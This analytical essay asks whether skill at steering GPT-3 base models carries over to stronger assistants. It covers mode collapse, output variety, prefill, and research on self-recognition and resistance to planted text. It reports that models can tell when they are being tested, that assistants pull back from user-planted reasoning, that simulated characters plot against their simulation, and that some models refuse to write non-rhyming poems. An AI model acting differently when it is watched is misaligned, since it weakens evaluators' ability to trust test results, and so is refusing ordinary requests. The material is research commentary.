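Ge, Li and Huang (2025), in *WST*, trained small models to write instructions for larger ones. For maths, a model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote instructions for one with 7 billion. Training rewarded the smaller model whenever the larger one did better with the instructions than without them. The instructions improved the larger model's performance on most of the tests, even though it was much better than the smaller model at solving the problems.

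This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to steer a model more capable than themselves. Writing useful instructions is evidently a different skill from solving the problem. GPT-4o mini is a more capable model but had no such training, and its instructions made the results slightly worse on two of the tests.

It gives less support to practising on weak models, because the writer learned from the larger model's results, and its instructions didn't help before that training. A person learning the same way would have had to wait for the larger model and then practise on it.

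However, Cheng, Li and colleagues found in *S2LPP* that small and large models tend to do well with the same prompts for answering questions, and they used a small model to choose prompts for a larger one. If this holds more widely, someone who learns which of two wordings works better on a weak model will often be right about a strong one too. But the small model chose among ready-made templates, which is very different from deciding how a story should continue.

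### Is working with AI a separate ability?

Janus's prediction also assumes that people differ in how well they steer a model, not just in how much they know about the subject. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) tested something close to this with 667 people who solved reasoning problems alone and with AI. Its statistical method estimates each person's ability and each problem's difficulty together, so solving a hard problem counts for more.

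*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reports evidence that people's ability to solve problems with AI is distinct from their ability to solve them alone. A statistical model with two abilities per person predicted the answers better than a model with one, by a margin about five times its standard error. Some people also solved problems with AI that neither they nor the AI could solve alone.

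People who were good at working out what others know and think did better when working with AI, but not when working alone. Riedl and Weidmann suggest that these people notice what the model is missing and explain it. This resembles diagnosis, one of the abilities Janus's method relied on. The ability to work out what others know and think also varied within each person from moment to moment, and the AI's answers improved when the person considered its perspective more carefully. So part of what looks like skill may be taking care, which beginners can also do.

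In the study, Llama 3.1 8B, a weak model, raised people's performance by 23 percentage points, and GPT-4o, a stronger one, raised it by 29. But the existence of a separate ability doesn't mean that the same people have it with every model. Someone who works well with Llama might rely on habits that are useless with GPT-4o. The ability's link with understanding other people gives some reason to expect it to carry over, because a person brings that understanding to any model. However, people have that understanding before they use their first model, which weakens the case for early practice.

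### What experienced users can tell us

In Jahani and colleagues' study, participants who said they rarely used generative AI copied the pictures slightly better on average. If practice builds the ability to steer AI, people who use it often should have done better. Participants who programmed often did worse, while those who said their jobs required critical thinking did better.

The result for AI use is fragile, since it disappeared in some of the more cautious tests. It may also reflect differences in how people worked. The more successful participants tended to keep most of a prompt and refine it, whereas frequent AI users changed more between attempts. After a poor result, moderate changes tended to help, but very large ones helped no more than moderate ones and on some measures did harm. After a good result, small changes worked better. The frequent users' earlier experience gave them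 no visible advantage on this task, but most of it probably came from chatbots rather than image generators, and few of them can have practised as intensively as Janus.

Developers have records of far more people than any experiment includes, and could compare new users with those who have had an account for months. That comparison would be seriously flawed, because people choose whether to keep using a model. Suppose 1,000 people sign up. Half of them succeed in 80 per cent of their conversations and half in 60 per cent, and nobody ever improves. New users then succeed 70 per cent of the time. If 400 of the first group and 100 of the second are still there six months later, the experienced users succeed 76 per cent of the time. The increase would look like learning, although it comes entirely from the less successful users leaving at a higher rate.

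Experienced users may also bring different tasks, either easier ones because they have learned what the model can do, or harder ones because they trust it more. Following the same people from their first day would correct for the bias from those who leave, but not for the change in tasks. Developers also often replace the model within six months, so even steady improvement in one person's results may come from the new model.

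## Changes in models other than gains in power

Premise (3) of Janus's argument, that a skill carries over to more powerful successors if it doesn't depend on weaknesses, is doubtful when the successors are a different kind of model. GPT-3 was a base model, but most of the models developers now offer to the public are assistants.

Janus avoided post-trained models partly because their outputs vary less and partly because they are designed for exchanges in which a user asks and an assistant answers, which didn't suit most of what Janus wanted to do. *Cyborgism* describes ChatGPT as playing one limited character that tends to answer in similar ways each time. It is hesitant to reason about unlikely hypotheticals, and users have to work to get it into other roles. A model can have all these traits and still be far more powerful than GPT-3.

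### A reply that kept returning to the same ending

Janus had studied this problem at Conjecture, an AI company, before making the prediction. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, which Conjecture published in November 2022, compares davinci with text-davinci-002, a model that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. Mode collapse means that a model strongly favours a few of the many continuations that would make sense. When Janus asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 nearly always replied that there was no one answer, and gave many of the tokens in that reply a probability above 99 per cent. Davinci's replies varied much more.

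Editing the text didn't help much either. Janus set the model to always take the most likely token, inserted a sentence about people who mistake shadows for substance, and let the model continue. The next lines fitted the new sentence, but the reply ended with the same sentence as before, word for word. Janus called such endings "attractors" and had not found any in the base model. Janus had to make several more edits before the reply reached a different conclusion.

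Fiction had the same problem. Janus tried to generate stories told by a lawyer whom LaMDA, a Google chatbot, had hired. The lawyer kept leaving soon after the story started, and branching from a slightly later point led to nearly the same events.

An obvious remedy is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more likely. At 1.4 this made little difference, and at 1.9 the text turned into nonsense. To see why, suppose the favoured token has a probability of 99 per cent, a sensible alternative has 0.9 per cent, and 10,000 nonsensical tokens share the remaining 0.1 per cent. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. At 1.4, the sensible alternative reaches 3 per cent. At 1.9, it falls below 3 per cent, while the nonsensical tokens together reach 66 per cent.

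Janus first blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method described in the InstructGPT paper, but later learned that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 that way. According to *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, OpenAI had fine-tuned it on samples that people rated highly, and some models trained with RLHF had more varied outputs than their base models. Janus had described the behaviour correctly even though the explanation was wrong, as Nisbett and Wilson's work on self-knowledge would lead us to expect from someone with a good feel for a model.

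### How much variety post-training removes

Later studies measured the loss on models whose developers publish both the base and the post-trained version. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, used a quantity they call the branching factor, which is roughly how many tokens a model is choosing between at each step. If H is the entropy of the output, a measure of how unpredictable it is, and N is its length in tokens, the branching factor is

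B = e^(H/N)

A model that chooses evenly among four tokens at every step has a branching factor of 4. If it gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the branching factor is only 1.38, even though there are two options.

Yang and colleagues generated 50 outputs per prompt from base and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, on tasks that included writing stories, writing news and answering exam questions. Post-training typically cut the branching factor to between a half and a fifth of the base model's. The cut was largest at the start of the output, where the branching factor could fall from 12 to 1.2. If it stayed at those values for five tokens, the base model would effectively have about 250,000 openings and the post-trained model two or three.

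The branching factor counts tokens separately even when they express the same idea. A model that finds "big" and "large" equally likely scores higher than one that strongly favors either word, though the resulting sentences mean nearly the same thing. Some of the tokens that post-training removes would also have led to nonsense. The figures therefore show that the range of likely next tokens has become much narrower, but they don't measure how many *useful* continuations a user like Janus has lost.

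### Greater power or a different kind of training?

These results also help separate two changes that "more powerful" can refer to. Yang and colleagues compared how post-training, model size, model generation and the amount of detail in the prompt affect the branching factor. Post-training had a far larger effect than the other three.

West and Potts (2025) provide a cleaner comparison in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*. They compared the base model of Llama 3.1, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four post-trained versions at each size. One was Meta's own assistant, and the other three came from Tulu, an openly published post-training recipe. Each model played 500 ten-round games of rock paper scissors against a program that could see the model's probabilities and always countered its most likely move. In a second game, the model chose a hiding place and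 the program searched the place the model was most likely to choose. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost. A completely unpredictable player would score 0 in the first game and 71.4 in the second.

| Version | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Meta's assistant | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |
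| Tulu, examples only | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu, preference training | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu, full recipe | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |

Every post-trained version did worse than the base model of the same size in both games. The larger model did better in eight of the ten comparisons, and the two exceptions both involved Meta's assistant. So on these games, a more powerful base model kept the trait that Janus's method needs, and post-training removed much of it.

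Size doesn't always help, however. When West and Potts asked models for a single random number from 0 to 10, the larger models' answers were less evenly spread than the smaller models' answers, even without post-training. Post-trained models' answers were about ten or more times as far from an even spread as those of the base models, mostly because they produced 7 too often.

The loss of variety also depends on how developers post-train a model. Yang and colleagues tested one set of models on a story-writing task at successive stages of post-training. Training on example answers cut the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and training on people's preferences then cut it to 2.17. A variant that kept collecting preferences on the model's latest outputs avoided part of the loss. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tested 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open family of models,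 on 15 tasks and found that the same training method removed different amounts of variety depending on the data. The loss came from the models' weights rather than the format of written reasoning, so users probably can't undo it just by turning the reasoning off.

Reasoning models may leave even less choice. Llama models trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had a lower branching factor than ordinary assistants at every length Yang and colleagues compared. But the comparison used exam questions, where a good model ought to converge on one answer, so it is weak evidence about stories.

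### Choosing among fewer continuations

Post-training weakens selection most when the user wants something unusual. Suppose 5 per cent of a base model's continuations have a certain property, and post-training cuts this to 0.1 per cent. By the selection formula, the chance that 100 samples include at least one suitable continuation falls from 99 per cent with the base model to 10 per cent with the assistant. The user would need about 4,600 samples from the assistant to restore the 99 per cent chance.

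Post-training can also make a wanted property more common, as it did with InstructGPT's explanation of the moon landing. Users who can say what they want have often gained from post-training, because a plain request may now raise the probability of that output far more than post-training lowered it. Users who hoped to come across something they couldn't have described in advance, such as an objection nobody had thought of, have lost more.

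Asking doesn't always work, though. Branwen's *Generative AI mode collapse* mentions models that refuse to write poems that don't rhyme.

West and Potts ran a small poetry contest that shows a trade-off between originality and pleasantness. For each of four everyday topics, raters compared 15 short poems, five from the base model and five from each of two assistants. All three models had 70 billion parameters. The base model wrote the most original poem on every topic, which would happen by chance one time in 81 if the three models were equally original, but it never wrote the most pleasant one. Its poems were mostly unpopular, with a median rank of 10.5 out of 15, but one was the raters' favourite on its topic.

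Because of this pattern, a user who takes the first poem is better off with an assistant, but one who reads many and keeps the best may do better with the base model. Four contests are too few to show how often that happens.

### A fault for one purpose and a strength for another

Kees and Janus pair each of the four faults they find in GPT models with an advantage for someone who steers them.

| As a fault to correct | As a strength to use |
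|---|---|
| The model doesn't pursue a goal | It follows any line of thought without resisting |
| It loses the thread of a long document | It approaches each problem afresh and can't get stuck in a rut |
| It has no firm grip on the actual world | It plays many characters and reasons from impossible assumptions |
| Its outputs are unreliable | Its best outputs are unusually good |

*Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (2024) points out that early models' incoherent personalities caused trouble in conversation but helped anyone who wanted to sample literature from many perspectives.

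Yang and colleagues tested Llama 3 70B on science exam questions. With settings that exclude the least likely tokens, it got 78.0 per cent right as a base model and 78.5 per cent as an assistant. When they sampled from the models' full range of outputs, the base model fell to 63.5 per cent and the assistant only to 75.9. The base model's variety lowered its score by 14.5 points on a test where each question has one right answer. A developer selling a product that has to answer such questions has good reason to remove that variety.

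Whether these traits are "temporary weaknesses" therefore depends on whether they are judged by the developers' purposes or by those of the person steering. If a weakness is anything developers want to correct, Janus's method depended heavily on weaknesses, and premise (2) is false. If a weakness is only what gets in the way of the person steering, premise (2) may well be true, but premise (3) is false for assistants, because developers have reduced traits that weren't weaknesses in this sense, and a skill that relied on them works less well.

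The argument works much better if Janus's prediction is read strictly, as covering only more powerful base models, because nobody has set out to remove their variety. Kees and Janus themselves warned that correcting GPT's flaws tends to interfere with its greatest strengths. The strict prediction was reasonable, but it doesn't apply to most products that ordinary users see.

### Getting the variety back

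Users may be able to restore some of the lost variety, and Janus found two early ways to do so. When Janus asked text-davinci-002 for a random number between 0 and 100, the model usually gave one number, such as 97, 33 or 42, a probability of 10 to 70 per cent. For one of the two ways, Janus presented the request as a session with Python, a programming language that can generate random numbers, and the resulting distribution was even flatter than davinci's.

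In the second case, the user Riley Goodside had concluded that GPT-3 had no knowledge of what letters look like, because it described them all as arrangements of rectangles and lines. Janus suspected mode collapse and gave text-davinci-002 a few sample descriptions that each took a different approach. The model then described other letters fairly accurately.

These two cases are some of the best evidence for Janus's prediction. Janus recognised from the output what had gone wrong and fixed it by changing the kind of document the model was continuing, as a skilled user of a base model would. Skill with base models was therefore useful on a model that had been trained differently. But text-davinci-002 still let users write the whole document, while most people now use these models through chat. The Python code worked much less well when Janus put it inside a chat.

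A simpler method is to ask for several answers at once. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version called verbalized sampling, in which the user asks for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then picks from them. It attributes the loss of variety partly to raters, who tend to prefer familiar text, so training on their ratings pushes each answer towards the most typical one. By requesting a list with probabilities, the user asks the model for a range of answers instead.

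West and Potts ran a similar test, asking for ten random numbers in one reply. They scored how far the numbers were from an even spread, so a lower score is more even. Among the 70-billion-parameter models, the three Tulu versions now spread their numbers more evenly than the base model, scoring between 18.3 and 22.9 against its 29.2. Meta's assistant scored 43.6. The smaller assistants still spread their numbers far less evenly than their base model, with scores from 52.3 to 129.1 against 13.9.

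The assistants spread their numbers out partly by avoiding repeats. Ten random draws from eleven numbers usually include about three repeats, but the assistants' lists most often had none. Avoiding repeats is a fault in a random number generator, but it helps someone who wants five different objections to a footbridge. Those five may not include the strange objections a base model might produce. Anyone can learn in a minute to ask for a list, so if this method works well, it restores variety without giving experienced users much of an advantage.

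Unexpected text can also widen the range of continuations. When Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of some outputs with random tokens, the branching factor jumped, then fell again as the model continued. They also gave models a plan, followed by a message about how it was going. The branching factor was higher after news that part of the plan had become impossible than after news that it was going as expected, although the effect was smaller in heavily post-trained models. A user who interrupts a dull reply with bad news may therefore have a wider range of continuations to choose from in the next few lines.

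The timing of a branch may also matter. Yang and colleagues had a reasoning model answer exam questions, kept the first 25 or 200 tokens, and generated the rest again. Accuracy dropped sharply, and they concluded that users should branch early, before the model commits itself. This would count against Janus's habit of branching every paragraph or so. But the result is puzzling, because an output generated in two stages should be exactly as good on average as one generated in a single run with the same settings. Something else about the setup, such as which outputs they started from, probably contributed to the drop.

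Developers may eventually fix mode collapse. *PRISM* (October 2026) still treats it as a problem, but mentions newer training methods that reward rare outcomes. If these methods succeed, the narrowness of assistants would prove temporary, and Janus's way of working would become more useful with them.

### How much of the base model remains inside an assistant?

Intuitions about base models should help more if post-training changes the model only slightly. Yang and colleagues think post-training mainly steers the model towards certain opening words, such as "Sure", which lead into predictable text that the base model could already produce. To test this, they had Llama 3 70B's base model write answers, with a much smaller assistant model supplying one word whenever no next token had a high probability. Most of these words came near the beginning, and the branching factor (roughly, the number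 of plausible next tokens) then fell as it does in assistants.

*Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* describes an experiment that supports the same idea. Its author left the weights of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model with about 4 billion of them, unchanged and trained between 92,000 and 276,000 numbers to add to the model's internal activity as it ran. With these additions, the model answered questions and referred to itself as an AI assistant. One version, trained on 1,250 conversations, typically got through six to eight exchanges before it began writing the user's lines as well.

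The title overstates the result, since learning from conversations is a kind of training after pre-training. The author tested only a small model on 25 tasks, using another language model as the judge, and sometimes disagreed with its scores. Still, the result suggests that turning a base model into a basic assistant takes surprisingly little.

Both experiments start with a base model and make it behave like an assistant. Janus would need to do the reverse, and draw the base model's range out of an assistant that still has it. Text-davinci-002 showed that this is sometimes possible, but its attractors showed that changing a few words may not be enough. Commercial assistants have gone through far more post-training than either experiment imitated, and may have less of the base model's range left.

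### Base models and prefill

A skill that would work on more powerful base models is useless to someone who can't access one. Access was already a problem in spring 2023, when OpenAI gave researchers access to the base model code-davinci-002 but let most outsiders use GPT-4 only in its post-trained form. People practising Janus's method therefore had to choose between a base model and a stronger post-trained one.

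Openly published base models partly solve this problem. West and Potts ran the 70-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3.1 on four professional graphics cards, and the Qwen experiment needed only one consumer card. Someone with a copy of the weights can generate as many continuations as they like and edit any part of the text, and no developer can take the model away. But this preserves the full value of Janus's skill only if developers publish base models about as strong as the best assistants. If the strongest open base model is much weaker than those assistants, a user has to decide whether better control is worth the loss in capability.

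Prefill gives users some of this control over an assistant. The user writes the beginning of the model's reply, and the model continues it. In the footbridge example, a user could open the reply with "The bigger problem is" instead of asking for a bigger problem. This resembles Janus's habit of typing half a sentence and letting GPT-3 finish it, and it is the closest a chat format comes to the old method.

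If Yang and colleagues are right that a reply's opening words account for much of the narrowing, prefill lets the user replace those words. But Janus's test with the bugs question suggests a limit. Janus inserted a sentence into the reply and let text-davinci-002 continue, which was in effect a long prefill, and the reply still reached its usual ending.

Whether a user can prefill a reply also depends on who runs the model. Someone running an open model can always write the start of the reply, but a company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse to accept prefills. A user might then still be good at writing openings but unable to use that skill on the company's model.

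### What practised users did with later models

*Situational awareness example* (Chakrabarti, 2023) is a rough record of people using both kinds of model at AI Safety Camp, a research programme where Kees led a group on cyborgism in 2023. It describes sessions with code-davinci-002 and GPT-4 in which participants practised getting simulated characters to realise that they were in a simulation. With code-davinci-002, this was sometimes easy to do by accident but not always easy to do on purpose. This is slight evidence against the idea that people can steer base models to precise targets, although the participants were still learning.

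In one session, Chakrabarti began a dialogue between Trurl and Klapaucius, two Stanislaw Lem characters, who had just discovered that they were simulated. The base model wrote them plotting to attack the simulation, but one of the longer continuations drifted into gibberish about quantum beams. Chakrabarti then picked a continuation that hinted at a plan and gave it to GPT-4 with further prompts, which led to more realistic planning.

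Here the base model supplied variety, the user selected from its output, and the assistant did the work that needed coherence. This division of labour leaves a use for Janus's skill even when the most powerful model is an assistant, as long as the user also has a base model. The example doesn't show that the skill improved anyone's results with GPT-4 itself. Chakrabarti calls the findings weak hunches, and nobody compared them with what a beginner could have got by asking GPT-4 for the whole dialogue.

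Janus has continued to study later models, including assistants. *A conversation with Anima Labs* (2026), by an independent researcher in collaboration with Janus and two colleagues, reports a November 2025 discussion about whether language models can observe their own internal states. The writer argues that nobody would have noticed the unusual personality of Claude 3 Opus, one of Anthropic's assistants, without people who spend long periods talking with models. This supports another benefit Janus had claimed for early practice, a readiness to notice strange behaviour, but that readiness has little to do with getting a model to produce a chosen text.

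Long experience could also distort a user's judgement. In *Takes from two months as an aspiring LLM naturalist*, a LessWrong writer worries that people who study models through immersive conversation come to overrate how interesting and meaningful the outputs are. The worry rests on very few cases, including one exchange with Janus. But it applies directly to selection, where the same person chooses the continuation and judges it. A user whose standards had slipped would feel that their steering was improving.

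## When a stronger model notices, resists or outpaces the steering

Premise (3), that a skill carries over to more powerful successors if it doesn't depend on weaknesses, faces another objection. A successor may have a new ability that makes an old technique fail. For example, a chess player who wins by laying traps wins less often against opponents who notice them. Someone could call the earlier opponents' failure to notice the traps a weakness, which would make this an objection to premise (2) instead, but the player would still have to learn another way to win.

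### Words the model did not write

Janus inserted short pieces of writing into GPT-3's output, and the model continued the combined text as one document. Pre-training gives a model no reason to distinguish its own words from a user's, because it only has to predict whatever comes next. Post-training mostly trains the model on the assistant's replies, so it may teach the model to tell them apart from other text.

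In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) showed Anthropic's Claude models a sentence and asked which word came to mind, but prefilled the reply with a random word such as "bread". When asked whether they had meant to say it, the models typically called it an accident.

They might have worked this out by rereading the conversation, since "bread" had nothing to do with the sentence. To check, Lindsey recorded a model's internal activity when it was about to discuss bread, and added that pattern to its activity before the planted word. Claude Opus 4.1 then became more likely to accept the word as intended, and even made up an explanation for it. Adding the pattern after the planted word had no similar effect, so the answer depended partly on what the model had been about to write.

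In another test, Lindsey told the models that a "thought" might appear in their internal activity and asked whether they detected one. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 detected and named the inserted concept in about 20 per cent of trials. None of the publicly available Claude models reported a thought in 100 trials without an inserted concept. The base models Lindsey tested gave so many false reports that they showed no overall ability to detect inserted concepts.

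Users can only plant text, so a study of planted text is more relevant to steering. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) started with 1,527 everyday choices, such as indie or blockbuster games. For each model, they kept the questions it answered the same way across seven wordings. They then planted text favouring the other option, as unfinished reasoning, as the first 25 or so words of the answer, or as a complete earlier reply.

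When asked whether any of its text came from someone else, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly identified 9 to 35 per cent of planted texts, depending on where they were placed. It never attributed its own text to someone else. Under the most favourable conditions tested, it caught 95 per cent of planted reasoning. But models rarely mention planted text without being asked. When 14 models were just asked to continue ordinary conversations in which replies had been swapped, only Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6, ever remarked on the swap.

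Some of this recognition is shallow. On records of programming work, GPT-5.2 was more likely to label an attempt as its own if it had succeeded, while Opus 4.6 labeled most of its own successful attempts as not its own. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited stray formatting tags that the testing software had left in another model's messages.

Models can also recognise invented situations. Wang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that leading models can tell when they are being tested (evaluation awareness), and consider this a direct threat to the validity of test results.

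### Does recognition come with power or with post-training?

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five assistants read answers to the same 20 prompts, written by themselves and by each other. Every model was more certain about the next token when the answer was its own. This effect seems to require both post-training and size. It was absent in the base version of Llama 3.1 70B and in assistants with about 2 billion parameters, and largest in assistants with about 70 billion.

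At that size, the difference in entropy was between 0.1 and 0.4. By the branching factor formula, a model had 11 to 49 per cent more plausible next tokens after reading another model's text than after reading its own. This might even help someone who wants more variety.

Janus's prediction, read strictly, is about more powerful base models, and this evidence has little bearing on it. The evidence does count against extending the prediction to assistants, at least for techniques that work only if the model can't tell who wrote what.

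Janus also has a reply based on experience with GPT-3. According to *Cyborgism*, characters in Janus's simulations "kept reverse engineering" the conditions they were in, and Janus made use of this, for example by getting the manual for Loom out of a story in which it happened. A user who makes the model's recognition of the steering part of the story doesn't need to hide the steering.

This reply works well for fiction and brainstorming, because a model can write a retired engineer's objections to a footbridge even if it treats the engineer as made up. Most of Janus's premises needed only this kind of cooperation. The reply is weaker when the user wants to know how a model would behave in a real situation, because a model that recognises that the situation is invented may behave differently.

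GPT-3's characters drew their conclusions from the text of the story, which Janus could read and edit. But Lindsey's results suggest that an assistant also compares a reply with its own earlier internal activity, which a user can't see or change.

### A pull back towards the model's own answer

A model can return to its usual answer without identifying the planted text. When Wang and colleagues planted reasoning for the option that Opus 4.5 normally rejected, the model moved away from that option 48.6 per cent of the time. In about half of those cases, it did not say afterwards that the reasoning wasn't its own. Across all models and conditions, detecting planted reasoning and resisting it were almost uncorrelated (0.08).

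Planted opening words, which are closest to the prefills a user might write, worked better. Opus 4.5 identified 28 per cent of them as foreign but went along with them anyway, and the published figures imply that it resisted at most about a fifth. But the preferences in this study were trivial, and a model might return more often to a preference that its developers had trained more heavily.

In every model, the odds of resistance were 6.5 to 32.4 times as high when the planted text opposed the model's preference as when it agreed with it. At these ratios, a model that moved away from 5 per cent of the texts that agreed with its preference would move away from 25 to 63 per cent of those that opposed it.

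Assistants also seem to choose a subject before they start writing. G. and Lindsey gave Llama 3.1 70B prompts such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", 50 times each. The assistant chose the same subject far more consistently than the base model did. When the researchers began the assistant's reply with a different subject, such as haggis, it was less certain about the words that followed than when the user had asked about haggis. The same opening made the base model more certain, presumably because the subject had been undecided until then.

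A planted opening mostly gave a base model information it lacked, but it conflicted with a choice the assistant had already made.

### Who is steering?

Kees and Janus define a cyborg partly by the claim that "the human is the only one steering". They contrast base models with agents, which resist attempts to steer them against their preferences. On their account, a base model has no such preferences and never makes a less accurate prediction to influence where the text goes.

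In a comment on the post, metasemi called this an important truth that is false if stated without conditions. The post's diagram shows a person and a model taking turns to extend a line of thought. Metasemi argued that steering also happens during the model's turns, because characters sometimes appear to pursue goals and the model has absorbed human values from its training text. For example, if GPT-3 writes an engineer who hates the footbridge, his comments will push the thread towards rejecting it, whether or not the user wants that.

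A simple calculation gives metasemi some support. Choosing one of five continuations supplies at most 2.3 bits of information. If the model in effect chooses among four tokens at each step, a 100-token paragraph takes 200 bits to specify. The user's choice supplies about 1 per cent of that, and random draws from the model's probabilities supply the rest.

A small share of the information can still decide where a text ends up because, as *Cyborgism* explains, preferences push thought in the same direction at many points and the small pushes add up. Random draws from a base model have no common direction, so a user who keeps choosing objections to the footbridge will usually get a thread full of objections. An assistant has consistent preferences of its own, which may push against the user's at every step.

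Suppose a user wants a thread that contains only objections, but the assistant tends to present both sides. If each comment has a 20 per cent chance of bringing back the balanced view, and the thread stays balanced after that, only 11 per cent of threads will still contain only objections after ten comments. The user can delete every balanced comment, as Janus would have done, but must keep doing so until the end. If the user instead explains, truthfully, that a colleague is writing the case in favour, and this cuts the chance to 2 per cent, 82 per cent of threads will contain only objections without any deletions.

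Like a manager's briefing, the explanation gives the model a reason to do the work differently. Writing a premise for GPT-3 was a different skill, because GPT-3 had no settled way of working that a reason could change. Some of an assistant's preferences are safeguards its developers built in, though, and a model that keeps to them despite a user's reasons is working as intended.

Experience with GPT-3 could still help a user notice the pull. Generating a text several times shows whether it keeps ending in the same place, as it would under a consistent pull, or just drifts to different ones. Janus used this kind of comparison to find the attractors in text-davinci-002. It is especially useful when a model silently drops a premise, because a user who reads only one reply may think the premise led naturally to that ending.

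Once the user has found the pull, dealing with it probably depends more on understanding what the model has misunderstood or is missing. Riedl and Weidmann found that people who are good at working out what others know and think do better with AI, and a good teacher or manager may have this ability without having used GPT-3. So part of the skill needed for assistants seems to come from dealing with people rather than from steering weaker models.

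The model can also influence the user. One reader of *Cyborgism* described becoming so immersed that the generated text no longer felt separate from their own thoughts, so what the characters said could hurt them. Janus, who had also experienced this immersion, replied that seeing several continuations at once made each one feel more arbitrary and so less affecting. Choosing among continuations therefore protects the user's judgement as well as directing the text. A chat window that shows a single confident reply doesn't provide this protection unless the user asks for others.

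### The limit set by human speed

Janus used to wait for the model to produce each continuation. Now the person often causes the delay, because agents can work for hours unattended, and a method that needs a human choice after every paragraph would slow them down.

A reader of *Cyborgism* objected, citing Amdahl's law, that the human would be the slow step and so limit the speedup. This reader would have been very surprised if cyborgism had sped up research by even 50 per cent. Another reader replied that agents would win eventually, but thought nobody yet knew how far AI under human steering could go.

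Suppose human choices take 20 per cent of the time on a project, and the rest becomes *s* times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/s)

| Speed-up of the model's part | Speed-up of the whole project | Share of the time then spent on human choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.6 times | 71% |
| 100 times | 4.8 times | 96% |
| No limit | 5 times | 100% |

However fast the model becomes, the project can't go more than five times as fast while the human choices take as long as before.

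An agent that skips those human choices avoids the limit, but it may produce something that nobody wants. If the model's part is ten times as fast, a run without them takes 8 per cent of the original time, compared with 28 per cent for a steered run. If every steered run succeeds, the agent produces usable work faster on average as long as more than 29 per cent of its runs are usable. At a hundred times the speed, that threshold falls below 4 per cent. This assumes that spotting the usable runs takes no time. Unless a program can check them, someone has to read them, so agents are also limited by how fast people work.

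Amdahl's law also assumes that the human part of the work is fixed, but a user can shrink it by making fewer, larger choices. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 words a minute for four hours. Choosing among five versions of each 100-word paragraph would take the user 80 hours, at two minutes a choice. Reviewing the work every half hour would take 80 minutes, at ten minutes a review.

Steering would then consist mainly of setting the goal, supplying the context and reviewing the results. The first two depend on writing constraints and predicting how the agent might misread them. A user who reviews an unfinished plan has to judge where it leads, as Janus did with a branch. When a result is wrong, the user can diagnose the error to decide whether to change the instructions, add a missing fact or run the agent again.

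Selection becomes much less efficient when the user can't intervene along the way. Suppose a project involves five decisions, and the agent has a one in five chance of making each one as the user would like. A user who can select at each decision would need about 25 attempts in total, while a user who sees only finished projects would need about 3,125 of them to get one with all five decisions right. If the user's instructions raise the chance to 0.9 for each decision, 59 per cent of projects will come out right. Someone whose main talent was choosing among continuations would therefore lose more than someone who was good at writing the premise.

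Kees and Janus might not accept this as a defence of their proposal. In *Cyborgism*, they call a system that takes an order and carries it out alone a "genie", and present it as the opposite of a cyborg. They also foresaw the pressure to build genies, which they compared to missile design. Better aim and a better shape make a missile more accurate only up to a point, because nobody can predict the wind perfectly. Adding a computer that corrects the course in flight overcomes this limit, but it means the designer hands over some of the steering. They warned that people would also be tempted to record how skilled users steer and automate it. A person's skill could therefore carry over to agents even though the arrangement Kees and Janus hoped to preserve does not.

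Longer runs also make the skill harder to learn. Kahneman and Klein argued that good intuition needs quick feedback, and with GPT-3 people got it within seconds. Someone who spends 200 hours on four-hour runs, one at a time, sees only 50 results, each reflecting many decisions they never saw. Practice on a fast, weak model offers far more feedback in the same time. This supports Janus's advice to start early, if what people learn by steering paragraphs also helps them steer whole projects.

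## Experiments that would decide the question

People who steered GPT-3 well in 2020 and now get excellent stories out of a 2026 model can't tell how much the early practice helped, because they have probably also used most of the major models released in between. Janus, for example, has kept studying later models. They also chose to spend months on GPT-3, perhaps because they were good at it from the start, and they usually judge their own results.

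### Why testimony can't settle it

Users' impressions of a model can be badly wrong. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025), in *What Lies Beneath?*, had 252 people identify faces in historical photographs using one of two face-recognition models, picked at random for each of eight rounds. After each round, participants judged whether the model had changed since the previous one. They were right 48.87 per cent of the time, which is about chance. They reported a change 57 per cent of the time when the model had changed and 62 per cent of the time when it hadn't, although one model returned about 20 possible matches per photograph and the other 378. An experienced GPT-3 user might do better than people who had only eight rounds, but even Janus nearly made a similar mistake about the model behind AI Dungeon.

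Usage records don't rely on people's memories, but the people who practise are still self-selected. Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-standing users' conversations succeeded, as judged by Claude, about 5 percentage points more often. The gap was 3 points when both groups were doing the same narrowly defined task, and 4 after further adjustments for the model, the type of use and the country. Anthropic suggests that people may learn by using the model, but notes that early users may already have been different and that those who got poor results may have left.

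*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) instead followed individuals, using the conversations of about 12,000 people who used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. The most active users completed more tasks than the others, but they already did so in their first conversations. Over a typical user's time with the chatbot, task completion rose by 2 per cent at most. The differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals.

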